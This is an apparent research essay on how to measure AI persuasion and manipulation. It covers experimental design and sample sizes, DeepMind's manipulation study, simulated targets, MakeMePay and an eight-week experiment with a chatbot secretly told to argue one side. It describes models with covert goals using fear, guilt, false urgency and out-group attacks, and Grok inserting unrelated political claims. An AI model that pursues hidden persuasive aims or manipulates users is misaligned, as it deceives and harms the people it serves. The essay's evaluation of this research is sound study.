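The same problem can make a strategy look more effective than it is. Petrova and colleagues illustrate reciprocity with a persuader who writes, "That's great! Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself." The other person had evidently agreed to give before the persuader offered to match the donation.

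The error can be large. Suppose the charity's agent talks to 100 willing people, 60% of whom give regardless of what it says, and 100 reluctant people, 20% of whom do. It tries guilt on 10 of the willing people and 50 of the reluctant ones. Of these 60, 16 give (27%), compared with 64 of the other 140 (46%). Guilt seems to lower the giving rate by 19 percentage points, though it had no effect on anyone.

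Statistical adjustment doesn't reliably solve this. When Petrova and colleagues adjusted for how positive and interested people sounded, guilt was still associated with less giving, but the link between commitment strategies and giving disappeared. There are two possible explanations, which can't be distinguished from the transcripts. Persuaders may have asked for commitments from people who were already keen, so the adjustment removed a false effect. The requests may also have made people keener and so more likely to give, in which case adjusting for keenness hid a real effect.

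Testing many strategies at once also raises the risk of a false positive. In their original analysis of the corpus, Wang and colleagues found that only one of ten strategies, donation information, was reliably linked to giving. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one such link by chance 40% of the time.

### Letting chance choose the strategy

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by choosing the strategy at random. The charity would write instructions for each strategy, and a computer would randomly pick which to use before each conversation. The groups assigned to each strategy would then contain about the same mix of willing and reluctant people, so a difference in giving larger than chance would explain would have to come from the instructions.

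The petition experiments described earlier are a good example to follow. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the strategy, the petition and the language model. In the experiment on strategies, about 3% of people dropped out after assignment, with no sign that dropout differed between strategies. This matters because if a guilt-tripping agent drives annoyed people away and researchers count only those who stay, guilt will seem more effective than it is.

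The charity would need a control conversation to measure the effect of the whole persuasion attempt. But if it has already decided to run an agent, it mostly needs to compare the strategies with each other.

Researchers also have to check that the model followed its instructions. A model told to build rapport might recite statistics instead. Coders can measure this in the transcripts, and mechanism ratings show what the targets noticed. But the main analysis should keep each person in their randomly assigned group, even if the model ignored its instructions. If the agent stops building rapport whenever someone is rude, for example, dropping those conversations would leave the rapport group with unusually polite people.

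The versions should match in length and facts, because a strategy can change both, as it did in the research on warmth. One way is to give every version the same list of facts and word limits, and have a program reject drafts that don't follow them before the target sees anything. But if rapport works in ordinary use partly by making conversations longer, the matched experiment will underestimate what the charity would gain from it. Running an unmatched experiment as well would show the full effect of the instruction in practice, alongside the strategy's effect when length and facts are held constant.

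The outcome should be something people do, such as signing or paying, and everyone, including the control group, should get the same chance to do it. Noels and colleagues separate such outcomes from proxies, such as how persuasive a message seemed. A message can score well on a proxy when nobody has changed their mind.

### Separating rapport, credibility and commitment

Suppose the charity wants to know which of its agent's three moves gets Maya to sign a petition for flood defences. For each move, it could write one version with the move and one without, keeping the facts the same.

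| Strategy | With it, the agent | Without it, the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rapport-building | Sympathises about her night shift | Thanks her for replying |
| Credibility signal | Says an outside auditor found that 91p of every pound went to relief | Says that 91p of every pound went to relief |
| Commitment request | Asks if she agrees that nobody should spend the winter in a flooded house | Asks if she has read about the floods |

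A factorial design tests every combination of strategies. Three strategies, each present or absent, make eight versions of the agent, and all eight end by asking for a signature in the same words. A ninth group has the control conversation. The table gives invented signing rates for the eight versions.

| | No commitment request | Commitment request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither rapport nor credibility signal | 36% | 38% |
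| Credibility signal | 37% | 39% |
| Rapport | 36% | 42% |
| Rapport and credibility signal | 37% | 43% |

The charity compares the two columns to find the average effect of the commitment request. The right-hand column averages 40.5% and the left-hand column 36.5%, so the request adds 4 percentage points. The credibility signal adds 1 percentage point in each column.

Rapport adds 4 points when combined with a commitment request and nothing without one. Warmth and tailoring interacted similarly in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. Testing rapport alone would have suggested that it has no effect, while always combining it with a commitment request would have made it impossible to tell which of them worked.

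### How many people an experiment needs

The required sample depends mostly on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The second figure is the experiment's power. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

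n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions that sign in each group, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

Suppose 21% of people sign after a control conversation and 41% after a persuasive one, a gap about the size of the average effect in the second petition experiment. Then n = 7.84 × (0.166 + 0.242) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 80 people per group. Now suppose one strategy gets 40% of people to sign and another gets 43%. Then n = 7.84 × (0.240 + 0.245) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,200 per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed, so a gap of 1.5 points would require nearly 17,000 people per group.

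An experiment that is too small can produce misleading results. If researchers looked for the 3-point gap with 80 people per group, they would have about a 7% chance of a statistically significant result. To be significant, the gap in their data would have to be at least 15 points, five times its true size, and about one in seven of the significant results would favour the wrong strategy. A journal that published only significant results from such experiments would publish large effects that other researchers could not reproduce.

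With about 1,000 people per strategy, the petition experiment had 80% power only for differences of about 6 percentage points or more between two strategies' signing rates, if roughly 40% of people signed. Adjusting for people's earlier support for the petition would increase power a little. Eight strategies give 28 possible pairs to compare, so researchers should specify the comparisons that matter before they see the data.

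A factorial design needs fewer people to test the same strategies. With 1,050 people in each of the eight groups, or 8,400 in all, every strategy can be tested by comparing 4,200 people with 4,200 others. Testing each strategy separately against one shared comparison group would take 16,800. Interactions require more people because each one is a difference between two differences. Detecting a 3-point interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a 3-point average effect, or nearly 34,000.

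### Why strategies differ so little

Earlier research on messages would lead one to expect small gaps. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, the communication researchers Daniel O'Keefe and Hans Hoeken reanalysed meta-analyses of 30 choices a persuader might face, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. The meta-analyses covered 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. Across these choices, the average correlation between choosing the better option and persuading people ranged from almost zero to 0.29, with a median of 0.10.

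The studies averaged about 244 people each, but detecting a correlation of 0.10 with 80% power takes nearly 800. A typical study in this literature therefore had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a typical effect.

Studies also disagree because the effects themselves vary, not just because of sampling error. O'Keefe and Hoeken's prediction intervals show how large this variation is. For example, stories beat other formats by an average correlation of 0.07, with a confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.11, but the prediction interval runs from −0.11 to 0.24. Stories therefore help on average, but they could do worse than another format in a new campaign.

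For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included zero. The exceptions were giving more evidence and the disrupt-then-reframe technique, in which a seller says something odd, such as a price in pennies, and follows it with a reason to buy. When O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at effects under a particular condition, such as a certain type of audience, 90 of 93 prediction intervals still included zero.

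Persuasion can be strong even when these figures are small. O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that their figures describe the difference between two messages, which will be small if both work well. In the petition experiment, every strategy had a large effect, and the differences between strategies were small.

The comparison is partly an analogy, because the review left out research on sequences of requests, such as foot-in-the-door, and most research on who delivers a message. Its nearest equivalent to a credibility signal is naming the source of one's information, which had an average correlation of 0.07 and a prediction interval that included zero. But its lesson about variation also applies to agents. An experiment with one set of instructions and one petition tests only one way to build rapport and one cause. Using several of each can show whether a strategy's advantage holds across different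 instructions and causes.

### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to measure a model's strategies and their effects together. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

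About a third of participants read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the model, which had a covert goal. For half of these people, the model was also instructed to use manipulative cues, which the paper calls explicit steering. For the other half, it was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation, with no mention of manipulative cues.

In the policy experiments, participants discussed proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Afterwards they could sign a petition and give part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided imaginary savings between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a real bonus on their strategy. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements and could give up part of a bonus to try one. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and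 supplements, and told participants so at the end.

Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change in two ways. People who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards counted as changed if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who already agreed, or were neutral, counted as strengthened if they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full agreement, so someone at 60 would have to reach 80. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

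| Outcome | Information cards | Model with a covert goal | Model also told to use manipulative cues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
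| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was most effective in finance. In policy, it changed beliefs and gained signatures, but the rise in donations could be due to chance. In health, only the model with manipulative instructions reliably got more people to change sides than the cards did, and neither version reliably raised spending.

The cards may partly explain the health result. The health cards contained reviews from supposed users and changed more minds than the cards in the other two domains, which left the model less room to do better. Participants in the health experiments also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable.

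The signatures depend partly on the beliefs. People saw only a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers counted signatures that served the model's goal. Anyone who switched to the model's side was therefore shown the petition that counted, so signatures could have risen even if the model had not made people more willing to act.

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, making the target doubt their own perception, and making them distrust the people and institutions around them. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the instructions asked for them, and in 8.8% when they did not.

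More than tripling the cues barely changed the outcomes. In policy, the two versions of the model did not differ reliably on any of the four measures. This is the study's main evidence that propensity and efficacy need to be measured separately. But with about 1,200 people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 3 or 4 points in signing. Cues were also not the only difference between the instructions, since only one version told the model not to deceive. The result shows that asking for manipulation added little when the model was already arguing for one side, but individual cues may still be harmful.

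Some cues correlated with belief change. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. But cues were not randomly assigned to conversations, so these correlations have the same weakness as those from the donation dialogues. For example, the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues present the correlations as exploratory and did not correct for the number of cues and outcomes they tested.

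People in India differed from those in the UK or US on 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and policy, for instance, they were more likely to commit themselves or their money, though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons pooled the experimental conditions, so they show that people in different countries respond differently to the task as a whole, but not that the model's advantage over the cards differed between countries.

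### Simulated targets

Few developers will recruit 10,000 people for every new model, so many researchers replace the human target with a language model. Akbulut and colleagues also did this to supplement their work with real people. When simulated participants took part in the policy conversations, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of responses with explicit instructions and 22.3% without. The order of the two conditions was the same as with real people, but both rates were more than twice as high.

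In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested simulated targets person by person. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after showing them three Reddit comments on each topic. Six language models then played each participant, using that person's demographic details and personality scores.

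When the models were also given a participant's real starting view, five of the six showed no reliable bias towards one side in the views they predicted. A model can be unbiased and still predict individuals poorly, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5 Mini was almost exactly right on average but missed individuals by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, missed by 0.6. When the models had to guess the starting views, all six failed, and the personal details did not consistently help.

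The simulated people also changed their minds more often than real people but by less, and their final views were mostly too close to neutral. The models could not predict which comments people would find convincing, which is a serious fault in a tool for comparing strategies. Pohl and colleagues add that errors would build up over a longer exchange, because each simulated change of mind becomes the starting point for the next.

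Simulations can also predict effects that don't appear in real users. Noels and colleagues describe a study by Doudkin and colleagues in which simulated users showed large gains in environmentally friendly behaviour after talking to a personalised chatbot. Real users who talked to the personalised chatbot did not change their behaviour significantly more than those who talked to an ordinary chatbot.

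Some checks test only whether a simulation looks plausible. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 transcripts in which one model persuaded another, and the reviewers' judgements indicated that the target's changes of mind were reasonable in direction and size. This doesn't show that the reviewers would have changed their own minds. The check also covered only one pair of models, while Cheng and You used simulated targets both to score persuaders and to train them. Training a persuader this way made it better at persuading other models too, but it may have learned to exploit weaknesses that models share and people lack.

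A stronger check is to run the same task on both simulated and human targets. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), persuaders first faced a bot programmed to choose rationally, then faced people. The researchers told these people which preferences to act on, such as liking safety and disliking fast development, so even this design did not measure changes in anyone's real opinion. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists many other comparisons between simulated and real participants, including the wording of their answers and the structure of their personality scores, but a simulation could match people on these measures and still be wrong about which strategy works.

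### Model judges and persuading a model to pay

A model can also act as a judge and score messages, but its reliability depends on what it is asked to score. Cheng and You cite a finding by Durmus and colleagues that models' ratings of persuasiveness matched human judgements poorly.

Judges do better at recognising what a message contains, at least in easy cases. The judge in the DeepMind study agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, which included messages with and without manipulative cues. On a harder set with many borderline cases, it agreed with ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time. Experts' labels for a small sample of the hard cases were slightly closer to the judge's than to ordinary people's, but agreement was close to chance in both comparisons. The cue rates of 30.3% and 8.8% therefore depend on how this judge classifies borderline cases.

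Laboratory tests measure persuasion with scored games. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get a donation from another model that has $100. The test is fast and repeatable, and it measures a decision rather than an opinion about a message. But the second model doesn't need the money and may hand it over because it is playing along. OpenAI reported results only for model targets, so a high score shows that one model can exploit another, but there is no known way to estimate from it how much people would pay.

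Researchers can test whether a model is willing to attempt persuasion without a target to persuade. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to argue for harmful positions, such as support for radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. This measures propensity directly, but it does not measure how many people the arguments would have convinced, and nobody could ethically run an experiment to find out.

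Developers differ in how much of this testing they do. Google tested manipulation on human participants, using the DeepMind method, for its Gemini 3 Pro model card. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the overview of safety tests in xAI's card for the later Grok 4.6 does not list manipulation separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the model's risk in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. The framework for these ratings also covered persuasion until OpenAI removed it in 2025.

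## Whether measured effects last and appear in ordinary use

In most experiments on language models, researchers pay people to have a conversation and measure its effect within minutes. Maya isn't paid to discuss floods, and the charity wants her to still care about them next spring. In 2026, researchers published one study that measured persuasion while people used a chatbot for their own purposes, and another that followed up with people months after a persuasive conversation.

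### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) describe a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. They built a chatbot platform and paid people to use it for four weeks to make it familiar. Then they randomly divided the users into three groups for another eight weeks.

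For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It was to slip in one or two sentences when a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or poverty, at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people used the same assistant without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one conversation in a survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

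Eight weeks of the hidden instruction moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden instruction changed support by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation changed it by 21. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the hidden instruction's effect grew over time.

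### What differed besides openness

These figures don't show that hiding persuasion makes it weaker, because the conditions differed in much more than openness.

| | Hidden instruction | Open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who met an argument for the assigned side | 44% | Everyone, by design |
| Main subject of the conversation | Usually something else | Basic income |
| Typical number of words on basic income | 54 per conversation that raised it | 212 |
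| When researchers measured attitudes | Up to eight weeks after the last argument | Immediately afterwards |

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it relates to many everyday subjects, and they expected nearly everyone in the first group to come across it. After five weeks, only a third had. They then added an economic news story and some suggested questions about money to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, sometimes without clearly taking the assigned side.

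Rarity explains part of the gap. Among people who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share who had met an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only the people whose exposure it changed, its average effect of 0.034 standard deviations implies an effect on them of about 0.07 (0.034 ÷ 0.51), still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

The rest may come from how little the assistant said and how much time passed before the final survey. A sentence or two in an answer about budgeting gives someone much less to think about than a conversation that answers their objections. The effect was larger, at 0.10 standard deviations, among people who had raised a suitable subject in the 24 hours before the survey. The researchers didn't assign people to that group, so this is only a hint that the effect faded within days.

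People whose earlier chats suggested more openings for the topic encountered arguments in more conversations (an average of 1.9, compared with 0.8 for the others), but the measured effect of the instruction was no larger for them. I would not conclude much from this, because an effect proportional to the number of conversations would have produced a difference of only about 0.03 standard deviations, too small for the study to detect.

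A pilot on the same platform is better evidence about the effect of hiding the assistant's aim. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which was secretly instructed either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. A hidden aim can therefore persuade people reasonably well once they are discussing the relevant subject, although the pilot was not preregistered and used a different topic.

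Some users noticed the bias about basic income. They rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, by about 0.13 standard deviations, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. They sent about as many messages as everyone else during the eight weeks, but the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

The experiment may overstate what a company could do, because few people have firm views on basic income, and the payments and extra features created opportunities to persuade that ordinary use would not. It may also understate it, because the instruction was deliberately restrained and nobody had trained the models to be more persuasive.

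### How fast the effects fade

Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the effect in the first was so small. Evidence on how long persuasion by a model lasts therefore comes mostly from single conversations.

The longest follow-up covers the experiments that compared AI with debaters, canvassers and online workers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Of the 4,055 people who had discussed policies, 2,782 replied. The table compares the results with those of shorter follow-ups.

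| Conversation | Effect at the time | Effect later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o on UK political issues | Counted as 100% | 36% to 42% after one month |
| Hidden instruction on social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks, 0.03 after about nine |
| AI on UK policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| Human persuaders on UK policies | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after five to ten months |
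| AI raising money for Save the Children | 21p of a £1 bonus | None detectable after about four and a half months |

Months later, the AI's remaining effect of 1.9 points was distinguishable from zero (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), but the human persuaders' remaining effect of 0.4 points was not. The follow-up was not preregistered, but people from the AI and human groups were equally likely to return. Politeness towards the researchers also does not easily explain an effect that lasts this long.

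The figure for GPT-4o comes from the earlier experiment in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion strategies. The rows involve different models and topics, so they don't show how a single effect fades over time. Some changes in belief may also last longer than others. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 20%, and the reduction was still present two months later.

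How much the fading matters depends on the persuader's goal. Save the Children keeps the money that people gave on the day, and a campaign that talks to voters the week before an election needs the effect to last only a week. The donation follow-up matters more to a charity that wants monthly donors, because it found that talking to the fundraiser did not detectably increase how much people gave from a new £1.

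### The case that attention is the limit

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Better persuasion does little for a campaign whose main problem is that voters won't talk to it. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a campaign using language models would spend $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 using traditional methods. That saving is useful, but much smaller than one might expect from replacing paid canvassers with software.

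Ben Tappin makes a more general version of the argument in his essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. The total effect of a message is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by its effect on each. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. For example, a message that moves each of a million readers by 1 point has 20 times the total effect of one that moves each of 10,000 readers by 5 points.

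People seldom raise politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. People who do raise politics are probably the most engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

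Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of effects in the world than to the laboratory results, and guesses that AI's persuasive ability falls between an average person's and an average professional's. But Linch counts attracting attention and building relationships as persuasive abilities, whereas Simon treats attention as a separate obstacle. If winning attention is a skill, better models might acquire it and the obstacle would shrink, but better arguments won't remove the obstacle if attention depends mainly on how much time people have and who owns the platforms they use.

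### Memory, relationships and control of a channel

The main reply is that some agents don't have to compete for attention. A person may already talk every day to an assistant that stores details from their past conversations. One company may also control what millions of people's assistants write.

Memory has had limited effects so far. In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues let some of the models draw on earlier chats. Participants noticed, rating these models' memory at 84 out of 100 compared with 33 for the others, but did not find them more engaging, likeable or helpful. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a model about relationships on five consecutive days. Changes in how close they felt to the model depended more on the repeated contact than on whether it had information about them.

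These trials tested whether being remembered makes people feel closer to a model. A persuader could also use memory to remind Maya of a promise or to ask her for money just after payday, but neither trial involved that.

A more serious gap in the evidence concerns established relationships. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders and targets were strangers, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. It is unclear whether months of contact with an agent would make its messages similarly effective. In the basic income experiment, the hidden instruction moved people who already trusted the platform by 0.060 standard deviations and others by 0.021, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

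It is also unclear whether the effects of repeated arguments accumulate. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) presents conversations from 770 Italian adults who each argued with the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. The study had no control conversation, so its data can't show how much of any change in opinion the model caused. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, which illustrates the attention problem.

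The strongest part of the reply is the point about control of a channel, because Tappin's own argument supports it. If reach matters more than persuasiveness, the owner of a popular chatbot has the scarcer resource. An open conversation was about ten times as effective as the hidden instruction, so it would have to reach roughly one user in ten to move average opinion as far as the instruction would if it applied to everyone. This assumes that volunteers would be as easy to persuade as paid participants. A company might find it easier to change one instruction for all its users than to get a tenth of them to debate basic income.

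The owner still has to avoid being caught. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and users noticed. Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect subtler efforts by regularly sending chatbots the same questions and checking whether the answers change. Such an audit works less well if a model has been slanted from the start. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Velez and three other researchers expect lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult, but warn that states that control AI development could build their preferred narratives into the technology.

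### Which strategies researchers have tested over weeks

Rapport-building has been tested for longer than the other two strategies in the charity's messages. Kirk and colleagues varied it for four weeks but did not measure whether people agreed to a request. The seven-day messaging study did measure this, but it had no comparison group without rapport.

None of these longer trials varied credibility signals. The policy follow-up comes closest, because the models had instructions to persuade with information, but each person heard the case in a single session and nobody compared the same facts with and without a credential or citation. In research on people, a credible source's advantage roughly halves within a few weeks, which suggests that this comparison would be worth making after a similar delay.

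Among these strategies, commitment requests by language models have the least evidence about effects over time. In the petition experiments, people could sign within minutes of making a pledge, and the donation follow-up involved a model assigned a different strategy. Delay matters most for commitment requests because the foot-in-the-door technique can backfire between people when the same person makes the second request immediately. If the charity's agent gets Maya to sign a petition on Monday and asks for a monthly donation on Thursday, the evidence for that approach comes from experiments in which humans made both requests.
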